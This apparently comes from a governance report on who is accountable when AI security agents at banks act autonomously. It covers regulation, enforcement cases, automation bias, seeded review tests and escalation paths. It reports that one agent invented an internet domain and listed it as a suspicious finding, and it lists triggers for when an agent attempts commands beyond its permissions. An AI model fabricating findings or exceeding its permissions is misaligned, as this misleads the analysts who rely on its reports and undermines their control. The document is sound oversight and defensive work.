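Security automation usually belongs with the holder of the Chief Operations function (SMF24), who is responsible for a firm's internal operations and technology. Not every firm has to have an SMF24, and a firm may split the function, for instance between a chief operating officer and a chief information officer. There is no separate function for AI. Aveni, which sells AI tools to financial firms, says in *SMCR compliance* that the regulators considered creating one and decided against it. On Aveni's reading, technology systems fall to SMF24, while model risk may fall to the chief risk officer. A security agent raises both issues, so two people's statements of responsibilities could each cover only part of it.

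The regulator can act against a senior manager under the statutory duty of responsibility only if it shows that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. A mistaken isolation may not involve a breach. Under a separate conduct rule, a senior manager may delegate work but must take reasonable steps to choose a suitable person and oversee how they do it.

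For a chief operating officer, reasonable steps might include asking how often the agent has been wrong about payment servers and what happens when nobody answers, then checking later that staff fixed whatever she objected to. She needs evidence that she asked, because a slide pack in her inbox shows only that somebody sent it.

The regime is changing, so firms should check the date of any template they use. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) changed statements of responsibilities, responsibilities maps, prescribed responsibilities and the 12-week rule, which lets someone cover for an absent senior manager without prior approval. Most of these changes took effect on 24 April 2026, with improvements to regulatory reporting and processes taking effect on 10 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). A second phase will need amendments to the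 Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026). The first phase aims to reduce paperwork and leaves the reasonable-steps test in place.

#### The management body under DORA

Article 5 of DORA gives ultimate responsibility for technology risk to a firm's management body, which in most companies is the board. The body must define, approve and oversee the arrangements for managing that risk. It must also set clear roles for every technology function, decide how much risk the firm will tolerate, and approve the policy on using technology suppliers. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

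This is a collective duty, so DORA, unlike the UK rules, doesn't require a statement for each director. But Article 50 requires member states to let authorities penalise members of the management body and other responsible individuals, subject to national law.

A board can't approve every playbook, and Article 5 doesn't require it to. But a board would struggle to claim it had set clear roles if nobody could find out who allowed an agent to disconnect the payment system.

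#### New York's annual signature

Under Part 500, a firm must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services by 15 April each year. The statement either certifies that the firm materially complied with the regulation in the previous calendar year, or acknowledges that it didn't, lists the sections concerned and gives a timetable for complying with them. The highest-ranking executive, usually the chief executive, and the chief information security officer both sign it. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

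The two signatories certify compliance with rules such as those on access privileges, incident response and risk assessment, not that every automated action was correct. The certificate must be based on enough documentation to demonstrate compliance. If a security agent has administrator rights over the payment servers, somebody has to be able to show the signatories how the bank limited those rights.

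A false certificate can lead to a penalty for the firm. In April 2021 the department fined National Securities Corporation $3 million for several failings, and found that the firm had wrongly certified its compliance for 2019 when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. The two signatures became compulsory only with the November 2023 amendments, so there is less evidence of how the department treats the individuals who sign.

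### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The UK's best-documented case on personal responsibility for technology deals closely with how far an executive can rely on a supplier's assurances, although it did not involve AI.

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred intact, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) says the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until 10 December to resolve. Two technology companies in TSB's group, together known as SABIS, had built the platform and were to operate it. They relied on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important functions.

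Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer, and his statement of responsibilities covered the bank's information technology and the design and management of the move. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS under the PRA's outsourcing rules, and the bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would cause instability.

About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to him that it was confident the platform would be ready, though some tests were still to come. It also passed on assurances from three of the four subcontractors it considered critical. All but one of the four assurances eventually given had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. The PRA described these statements as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" rather than reports of completed work.

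Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had examined what its subcontractors told it. On 17 April he attested to the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation was reliable. The board's papers didn't include the letter. He also had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with several services that went live early, including mobile banking and cash machines.

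The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. It set the penalty at £116,600, which was 15% of his relevant annual income of £777,357, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly or had breached the rules deliberately or recklessly. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million in December 2022. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) calls Abarca's case the first enforcement action against a senior manager for breaching the Senior Manager Conduct Rules.

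Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The move also took more than two years to prepare, which gave him many chances to ask questions, more than an executive has when approving one setting in a security tool. But the PRA's reasoning doesn't depend on the type of technology. It wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and held that contracts in the proper form were not enough if the bank's actual oversight fell short of them.

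When a supplier gives a bank an assurance about a security agent, the bank needs to check what somebody has done to support it. "We ran 400 tests on 3 March, the agent tried to exceed its permissions in two of them, and the logs are attached" gives the bank evidence it can ask about, while "We are confident that the new version will stay within its permissions" gives it only an expectation. The supplier may rent the agent's language model from another company, so the bank also needs to know whether the supplier tests that model after each change or simply passes on the developer's assurance.

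### What the FCA found in October 2026

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. They include 20 short case studies and cover AI that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another product or gives to staff as decision support, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The examples create no new requirements, and the FCA intends to update them.

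Some firms deployed AI tools before they set up clear governance. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that these firms had no clear route for raising problems or challenging decisions when risks emerged, and that adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms lacked a formal process to test, challenge and approve each use of AI.

Such gaps could easily arise with a security agent. For example, an engineer switches on automatic isolation during an emergency in March. When the risk department asks in September who approved it for servers, the engineer has changed jobs and nobody has consulted the head of card payments. The security team now depends on the feature, so whoever signs for it is approving something the bank would find difficult to turn off, whereas refusing it before deployment would have caused little disruption.

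The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, and other firms that had governance but did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. An ownership record can become outdated in the same way if an agent gains a new tool and nobody updates the description of the agent's scope.

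The FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents so that they can monitor and manage them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). For security teams, an inventory is most useful for agents the firm didn't knowingly buy, such as one that a supplier adds to an endpoint tool the bank has used for years, perhaps with some actions already enabled. Each entry should give the agent's supplier, its underlying model, the accounts it uses, the commands it can give and the decision owner for each class of action. An agent with no decision owner listed shouldn't have power to act.

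The FCA expects senior managers to understand the risks of AI in their area well enough to oversee and challenge it, though they don't have to become technical specialists. It regards owning those risks from the design stage as good practice. How much understanding is enough remains unclear. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman had expected clarification of how the Senior Managers Regime applies to autonomous AI. A month after the examples appeared, Rundle complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, since examples can't establish how many healthy servers an agent may disconnect before a chief operating officer should intervene.

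The FCA is firmer on general principles than on details. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulator said in a later statement on agents that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm builds an AI system or buys one. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in normal operation and under stress. An executive who can explain these three things about the payment server, and produce the evidence she relied on, would be in a much better position than one who could produce only an AI policy.

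### Bought tools and outsourced monitoring

Many firms buy their security agent, and some also pay an outside company to watch the alerts at night. A contract can transfer work and some of the cost of mistakes to these suppliers, but not the firm's duties to its regulators, as Article 28 of DORA confirms. Part 500 lets a firm hire an outside chief information security officer, but the firm must appoint a senior employee to direct and oversee that person.

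| A contract can provide | The bank keeps |
|---|---|
| Staff who watch alerts overnight | The choice of which actions they may approve |
| Notice before the supplier changes the model | The decision whether to keep using the agent after the change |
| Test results, logs and a right to inspect | The duty to read them and ask questions |
| A list of subcontractors and duties to supervise them | Responsibility for knowing whether that supervision works |
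| Help during an incident | Responsibility for the service and its customers |
| Compensation, up to a limit | Fines, lost customers and any loss above the limit |

A bank shouldn't count on compensation from a vendor, because it might have to sue for the money and the contract may cap the amount far below the loss. Delta Air Lines put the cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers wrote that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta has contested that in court.

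The bank needs notice of model changes because it has to repeat its tests after each one. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends stronger contractual rights to such notice. In one of the FCA's case studies, a firm had to redesign its product when the underlying model was retired.

Outsourcing monitoring changes who approves an action but not who owns the decision. Suppose an analyst at the monitoring company agrees to isolate a bank's server at 3 a.m. The analyst is the approver, but the decision belongs to the bank employee who authorised the company to give such approvals. She should have specified which servers the company may isolate, what its analysts need to check first and whether their silence counts as consent. Outside analysts are also less likely to know about the bank's planned work, which gives the employee more reason to leave the payment server off the list.

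Default settings need the same scrutiny. If the supplier ships the agent with a five-minute timeout and the bank never changes it, the bank has adopted the supplier's rule. Some firms in the FCA's examples relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, even though the firms remained accountable for the outsourced services. A supplier can't know what an hour without card payments costs a particular bank, so its default is a poor substitute for the bank's own decision about the timeout.

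### An ownership record for the payment server

The firm can put all this on one page for each important class of action. The record below is the one the bank in the invented case should have had on the Sunday of the incident, with the timeout rule it was using at the time. The names are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Action** | Isolate a payment server from the network |
| **Scope** | Either of the two servers that authorise card payments. No other payment system. |
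| **Limits** | One server at a time. Stated confidence of at least 50%. The agent may not restart, wipe or reconfigure the server. |
| **Approval** | The agent asks the on-call analyst. |
| **Timeout rule** | If nobody answers within five minutes, the agent isolates the server. |
| **Evidence relied on** | Supplier's test report of January. No check of stated confidence against the bank's own alerts. |
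| **Decision owner** | Ruth Calder, head of security operations. Signed 3 March. |
| **Deputy** | Martin Pugh, security operations manager. May suspend the permission but not widen it. |
| **Service owner's consent** | Sandra Iqbal, head of card payments. Accepts a stop of up to 30 minutes. Signed 5 March. |
| **Accountable executive** | Chief operating officer (SMF24) |
| **Supplier's duties** | Ten working days' notice of any change to the model. Logs within one hour of a request. |
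| **Review date** | 3 June, or earlier after any isolation |
| **Permission ends if** | the model or the agent's tools change; a wrongful isolation occurs; a test of reconnection fails; the decision owner leaves; or the review date passes without a new signature |

Writing the page is useful before anything goes wrong. Calder would have had to sign an evidence entry admitting that nobody had checked the agent's confidence scores. Iqbal would have had to decide how long card payments could stop, and she might have asked who would be awake to restart them. Either of them could have refused, or asked for the narrower rule that an unanswered request only blocks the suspicious connection.

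The deputy has less power than the owner. Someone must be able to withdraw the permission while Calder is on holiday, but a stand-in under pressure shouldn't be able to extend it to more servers. The conditions in the last row also need technical controls to enforce them. If the permission ends on 3 June but the agent's account still works on 4 June, the agent can keep isolating servers without anyone's authority.

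### Who decided at 02:15

Ruth Calder made the decision to isolate the payment server on 3 March, when she approved a rule under which the agent would isolate such a server if a request went unanswered for five minutes. The agent followed the rule at 02:15 on Sunday. The action was within the record's scope and limits, since it involved one payment server and the stated confidence was 60%. The analyst who did not respond made no decision about the server, and his silence led to the isolation only because of the rule Calder had approved.

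The model owner has to explain why a backup job scored 60%, and Iqbal has to answer for accepting a stop of up to 30 minutes. The chief operating officer may have to show what she did to check that Calder's permission was sound. None of this shows that anyone deserves punishment. A sensible rule can still isolate a healthy server, but Calder would find this rule hard to defend because she had no measured error rate to support it.

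The record is less helpful about what happened after 02:45. Card payments stopped for 75 minutes, but Iqbal, who owns the service, had agreed to only 30. Nobody decided that the stop should continue for the other 45 minutes. Calder is also accountable for that extra time, because she let the agent start an interruption without making sure that somebody would be there to end it.

Small changes to the facts would alter the answer. If the agent had isolated both servers, it would have exceeded Calder's permission, and the tool owner would have to explain why the software allowed it. If the supplier had replaced the model on the Friday, her permission would already have ended. The bank would then need to find out whether the supplier gave notice and who should have switched off the agent's access.

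Without a record, investigators would have to search the tool's configuration history for the login that set the timeout to five minutes. They might find an engineer who accepted the supplier's default during installation. He would have been technically able to let the agent stop card payments, but would have had no authority to accept the consequences for the bank. In that case, nobody entitled to make the decision would have made it, and the chief operating officer would have to explain how the agent came to have the power to stop payments.

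## Making human review effective

A decision owner who requires prior approval relies on the analyst who reviews the requests. If the analyst approves whatever the software proposes, the bank pays for review and still gets the software's mistakes. The approval log won't show this, because careful and careless approvals look the same in it. UK regulators want oversight that can change outcomes, so a bank needs to know what makes reviewers inattentive and how to detect inattention.

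### How approval becomes a habit

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations about language models. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview, and a few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager said that when the tool works well, people might skip one review because it is easier, then another, until the model makes decisions that nobody meant to give it. The practitioners blamed over-reliance on inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and models' persuasive explanations for wrong answers. They also thought that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with a machine. Interviews can't establish how often any of this happens.

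Experiments provide better evidence of such automation bias, but few of them involve security staff. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested 58 people, none of them professional analysts, on suspicious emails or network traffic. Participants did better overall with a language model's help, but accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. Each person judged only four or six examples, so the study is weak evidence of how people would behave over a full shift.

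The older evidence comes from aviation research. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students monitored a simple flight simulator whose gauges were always right. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. A security analyst can make the same errors by overlooking an attack that the tool didn't flag or by approving an isolation that the logs don't support.

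Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions, at least in medicine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group assessed 82% and 46% correctly.

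Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling a stream of mostly false alerts. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that intrusion detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%. Direct evidence of harm is limited. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people sorted simulated alarms, of which either 50% or 86% were false. The group with more false alarms was about 40% slower and its precision was 47% lower, but it did not miss significantly more attacks. The lower precision is weak evidence of fatigue, because real attacks made up a smaller share of that group's alarms. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), Roden, Layman and colleagues suggest that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms, which teach them what normal activity looks like.

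Rare errors are also hard to notice. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If analysts behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of a tool's mistakes as the tool becomes more accurate.

Analysts may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. The best measurement of this comes from a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that, in examinations performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres adopted it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Tariq and colleagues found some evidence of the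 opposite, as their participants seemed to learn from the model and did better when they later worked alone.

Finally, the way a screen presents a recommendation can discourage analysts from checking it. If it opens with "Isolate this server: high confidence", the analyst reads the logs with an answer already in mind and may look only for supporting evidence. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that the way a security tool frames its explanations affects both users' trust and their actions. But there is little research on analysts' approval decisions, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few empirical studies examine how trust signals affect escalation.

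### Analysts who overruled the AI

The most detailed field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), is more encouraging. Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the security team of a large university and built an AI agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports. The agent could read data but not change any system. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts over about three months.

The analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 98 cases but agreed with its verdict in only 72. The agent recommended no action for alerts it judged harmless, which left 70 that could have a recommendation. The analysts deleted the recommendation in 34 of these, or roughly half.

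Many of these disagreements depended on local knowledge. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same sign of a student running a network tunnel, which is ordinary at a university. In another case, the agent invented an internet domain and listed it as suspicious. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst found the error only by asking where the domain came from.

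A bank's staff may not be as careful with an AI agent as the analysts in the university study. Managers there gave access only to experienced analysts, who chose which alerts to run through the agent and used it at their own risk because the university had not officially adopted it. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study can't show how many mistakes the analysts accepted.

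### The staffing sum

Even a conscientious analyst needs time. Suppose the triage tool in the earlier base-rate example sends all of its roughly 110 flags a day for approval, and each takes 12 minutes to review:

110 × 12 minutes = 1,320 minutes = 22 hours

The assumed 12 minutes is close to the university's median of 11.5 minutes, which includes interruptions. The medians of the three most frequent users ranged from 7.6 to 20.6 minutes.

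To keep one analyst on duty around the clock, the bank needs five or six employees, allowing for holidays, sickness and training. That analyst's 24 hours of work a day can cover the total workload, but requests still queue when several arrive close together. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly 12 minutes, queueing theory gives an average wait of 66 minutes before the analyst opens one. CrowdStrike's average breakout time for 2025 was 29 minutes, so many intruders would have moved to other systems by then. With a second analyst always on duty, the average wait falls to about two minutes.

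The next table shows what happens when the volume changes.

| Situation | Requests a day | Analyst hours a day | Minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 110 | 22 | 12 |
| Volume doubles, staffing does not | 220 | 22 | 6 |
| Volume and staffing both double | 220 | 44 | 12 |
| Tool makes 90% fewer wrong flags | 20 | 4 | 12 |

In six minutes, an analyst can probably read the software's summary and open one log, but can't also phone the person who runs the machine. Managers may not notice the decline in review quality, because every request still gets an answer. If analysts take 12 minutes per request instead, 110 requests a day go unanswered and the timeout rule determines their outcome.

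### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Fewer requests

Reducing the number of requests has the clearest benefit because it gives analysts more time, regardless of any psychological effects. The bank can raise the score at which the tool asks for approval, combine alerts about the same event, or write exceptions for known harmless activity. One manager in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues said a model kept flagging the firm's nightly backups. An exception would eliminate one review every night, but an intruder who copied data at the same hour might go unnoticed. The exception should therefore cover only the expected machines and destinations.

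Most of the practitioners interviewed wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That makes sense if reviewers have time to check. But 220 requests a day at six minutes each would take 22 hours to review, and that workload could cause the missed attacks that the practitioners most feared.

#### Evidence before the recommendation

The university team's experience supports showing analysts the original evidence. At first the agent reported its lookups only as text, and analysts ran just three alerts through it in four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, captured by separate software so that the language model couldn't invent them. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the agent for 48% of their alerts. This shows that checkable evidence made analysts more willing to use the agent, but not that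 it helped them catch more of its errors.

Giving reviewers additional AI-written analysis seems to help less. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested such analysis on people who used an AI's advice to predict incomes and reoffending. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy or their over-reliance on the AI, whether they saw it all at once or in steps.

A stricter design hides the recommendation until the analyst has recorded a provisional answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first in a 2021 experiment, in which 199 participants judged the nutritional content of meals. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary AI explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A bank could reasonably require a provisional answer before anyone isolates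 a payment server, but analysts would probably resent meeting that requirement 110 times a day.

#### A required reason for approval

If analysts must give a reason only when they refuse a recommendation, approval becomes the easier choice. Requiring a reason for approval too removes that difference. The nearest evidence is a second experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment tested accountability, not written reasons, and a busy analyst can just type "agreed". It is better to require information that the recommendation doesn't contain, such as whom the analyst called or which log entry rules out planned work.

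#### Two reviewers

If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if the second simply follows the first, 20% do. In a 2000 aviation study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice.

The reviewers therefore need to work without seeing each other's answers. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) offers an analogy from AI review. It reports that a model reviewing its own reasoning in the same context could add new errors, while a design with a separate AI judge cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. That design also required stronger evidence before closing an alert, so separation may explain only part of the improvement.

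Requiring two reviews doubles the staff time, and the action can't start until the slower reviewer finishes. The extra time is justified for actions such as isolating every payment server at once, but not for isolating a single laptop.

#### Rotation and practice without the tool

Attention fades when people watch for rare events for long periods. In experiments with simulated radar work in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that performance dropped after about half an hour. A bank can rotate analysts between approvals and other work, though his experiments don't show how long analysts should read alerts before switching.

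Practice without the tool is a sensible response to the colonoscopy results, but there is more evidence for training with a faulty tool. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although still not completely.

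### Measuring whether review works

The override rate, the share of requests that reviewers refuse, is easy to calculate but hard to interpret because the same rate can result from good or poor review. Suppose analysts refuse 20 of 1,000 requests, or 2%. If the software was wrong 20 times, they may have caught every mistake. If it was wrong 200 times, they caught at most 10% of the mistakes.

A bank can interpret its override rate only if it knows roughly how often the software is wrong. In the base-rate example, 9% of flags are real, so careful analysts should refuse about nine requests in ten, and an override rate of 2% would be alarming. A high rate doesn't prove that review is good, because an analyst who refuses every request also refuses to contain real attacks.

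Seeded tests help separate these explanations. The bank mixes recommendations it knows are wrong into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. Security researchers have used similar methods. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) injected artificial attacks into a real monitoring system, with 124 students acting as analysts, to measure how a configuration change affected detection. They took the idea from gravitational-wave observatories, which add false signals to check their own methods. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial with 167 security analysts in which researchers changed an AI agent's verdict on malicious emails to "non-malicious" and added a plausible justification.

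A test approval request might recommend isolating a healthy server because of a routine software update. Analysts should know that tests take place but not which requests are tests. If an analyst approves a test request, the surrounding software must block the command. The bank should suspend testing during a serious incident.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded mistakes, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Catching 200 of 250 would narrow the interval to about 75% to 84%. Fifty tests a quarter take ten hours to review and are a small addition to the roughly 10,000 real requests. But an individual analyst who catches four out of five has a 95% interval of about 38% to 96%, so a bank shouldn't use such results to rank its staff.

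The result also depends on how realistic the tests are. Obvious mistakes inflate the catch rate, and frequent tests may make analysts more alert than usual. The bank therefore needs to model test errors on the tool's past mistakes and include some staged attacks where approval is correct. It can also check how quickly analysts approve requests and whether they open the logs. An approval after eight seconds may be justified if the analyst has just handled a related alert, but the bank needs to find out why if there are hundreds of them.

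### Whether review costs more than it prevents

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a field chief technology officer at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking AI customer-service agent. The piece argues that requiring human approval too often can cancel the savings from automation, and that banks need evidence of where review catches serious problems.

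McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) bases the figure on the consultancy's own work and gives no sample or method. The figure concerns customer service rather than security, and it leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure and the specialists who maintain the agent. A high share spent on people also doesn't mean a high cost, because if the price of running the model halves, that share rises even though the bank pays them no more. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight.

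*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) cites an estimate that labour takes 80% of a security team's budget. If an analyst costs £50 an hour, a 12-minute review costs £10, and 110 reviews a day cost about £400,000 a year. Whether that is too much depends on which actions the analysts review and how many mistakes they catch.

The invented costs used earlier for the payment server show this. A mistaken isolation costs £500,000, an attack left alone costs £2 million, and 9% of alerts are real. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly refuse one real attack in ten, and that an intruder does £100,000 of damage during the review. The average cost per alert is then:

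| Policy | Mistaken isolations | Attacks left alone | Damage during review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always isolate automatically | £455,000 | £0 | £0 | £455,000 |
| Never isolate | £0 | £180,000 | £0 | £180,000 |
| Review that catches 80% of mistakes | £91,000 | £18,000 | £8,100 | £117,100 |
| Review that catches 50% of mistakes | £227,500 | £18,000 | £8,100 | £253,600 |

The analyst's £10 makes no practical difference here. Good review is the cheapest policy, but review that catches only half the mistakes is worse than never isolating the server.

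The critics are right about laptops, where automatic action costs less than human review. Mistakenly isolating a laptop costs only £200, so automatic action costs an average of £182 per alert. Review with an 80% catch rate costs about £226, excluding any damage from delay, mostly because reviewers sometimes refuse to contain a real attack. Removing laptops from the approval queue saves money and gives reviewers more time for servers.

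On these figures, reviewing payment-server requests is worthwhile only if analysts catch at least 66% of the wrong ones. In the seeded test they caught 40 out of 50, or 80%, but the lower end of the range for that result is 67%, barely above the threshold. A bank with that result should keep the review and run more tests. If the catch rate were 50%, the bank would do better to leave the server connected and rely on narrower measures, such as blocking a suspicious connection, until the review improved.

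## Escalating an incident and reporting it to authorities

Escalation means passing a matter to someone with more authority or expertise when a stated trigger occurs, and within a stated time. Even after a careful review, an analyst may need to escalate a request to reconnect a payment server because she lacks the authority to approve it or cannot tell whether the server is healthy. The firm may also have to report the incident to its supervisory authorities, and some of their deadlines start while staff are still working out what happened.

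### Knight Capital's 97 unread warnings

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own trading software. The incident involved no attacker, security tool or AI, but it is relevant here because an automated system did great damage quickly and staff had no agreed way to stop it.

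The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events of that morning in a settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. According to the order, a technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on, so some customer orders would activate it on the eighth server.

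From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent emails that mentioned the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled" (Power Peg was the old function). It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30, which gave staff 89 minutes to find the fault before it could lose the firm money. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

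After the opening, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to the market after those had been filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account, but the monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and nothing linked that limit to an automatic stop. Knight had no procedures for such an incident. Its technology team searched for the fault while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

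Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. It would have lost far less if it had disconnected the system before looking for the cause, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

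A bank's security team can easily make the mistake of emailing a warning to a shared inbox, where everyone can read it but no particular person is responsible for acting on it. To count as escalation, a warning has to go to one named role, require an answer by a set time, and move to someone else if no answer comes.

### An escalation path for a payment service

The path below would suit a bank whose agent can affect card payments. All the times are illustrative.

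| Step | Trigger | Who answers (deputy) | Time to answer | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks for approval or gives notice of an action | On-call analyst (second analyst) | 5 minutes | Isolate or reconnect staff machines; block a connection |
| 2 | Step 1 does not answer, or the analyst cannot tell within 10 minutes whether the alert is real | Duty incident manager (duty IT manager) | 10 minutes | Isolate or reconnect one server; suspend the agent's power to act |
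| 3 | A customer service has stopped, or security and the business disagree | Duty executive (second executive) | 10 minutes | Stop or restore a whole service |
| 4 | The stop may outlast what the service owner accepted, or an intruder has reached customer data | Chief operating officer (chief risk officer) | 30 minutes | Start the crisis plan; inform customers |

Some triggers depend on impact, such as a stopped service, and others depend on uncertainty. An analyst who is unsure may keep investigating until she has something definite to report, so the ten-minute limit in step 2 makes uncertainty a sufficient reason to call.

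If the bank tries each deputy only after the first person has failed to answer, the three lower steps can take 50 minutes (5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10), but the bank's ownership record for the payment server allowed a stop of only 30 minutes. Calling each person and their deputy at the same time cuts the longest wait to 25 minutes. For an action that stops card payments, the bank can shorten the wait further by starting at steps 2 and 3 together.

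In the invented case, staff noticed the payment failures at 02:40 and restored the service at 03:30. If the isolation had triggered a call to the incident manager and the duty executive at 02:15, someone should have answered by 02:25. Assuming the repair still took 50 minutes, the service would have returned at 03:15, cutting the outage from 75 minutes to 60. Shortening it further would require a faster repair, for example by having someone on duty who could reach the contractor and was allowed to reconnect the server.

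Stopping card payments harms customers straight away, unlike stopping a machine tool. Yet firms often let many people stop a system and few restart it, because they assume stopping is the safe choice. If software can stop a service at 02:15, the bank needs somebody on duty then who can restore it.

Escalating too often also causes problems. If 2% of the 110 daily flags in the earlier example concerned customer services, the duty executive would get about two calls a day, most of them about harmless activity, and might start answering them out of habit. The bank can count the calls in which the executive changed something or made a decision that nobody else could make. If there are few, the trigger is too sensitive or the incident manager has too little authority.

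The FCA expects firms to have escalation triggers for AI, according to The Paypers, but lets them choose the triggers. A firm can test its choice with little effort by running the escalation process unannounced at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long people take to respond.

### When the automation itself fails

The path above assumes that the agent works and reports what it does. The bank also needs separate monitoring software to trigger escalation when it doesn't, since a broken agent may not report its own failure. These alerts should go directly to step 2, because the analyst's screen may depend on the agent.

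| Sign | Example of a trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected action | The agent tries a command outside its permissions, even if the attempt fails | Suspend its power to act |
| Burst of containments | More than 10 machines isolated in an hour | Check five of the isolated machines by hand |
| Silence | The agent processes no alerts for five minutes | Switch to playbooks and find out why |
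| Loss of logs | The agent's actions no longer appear in the central log | Suspend its power to act and look for an intruder |

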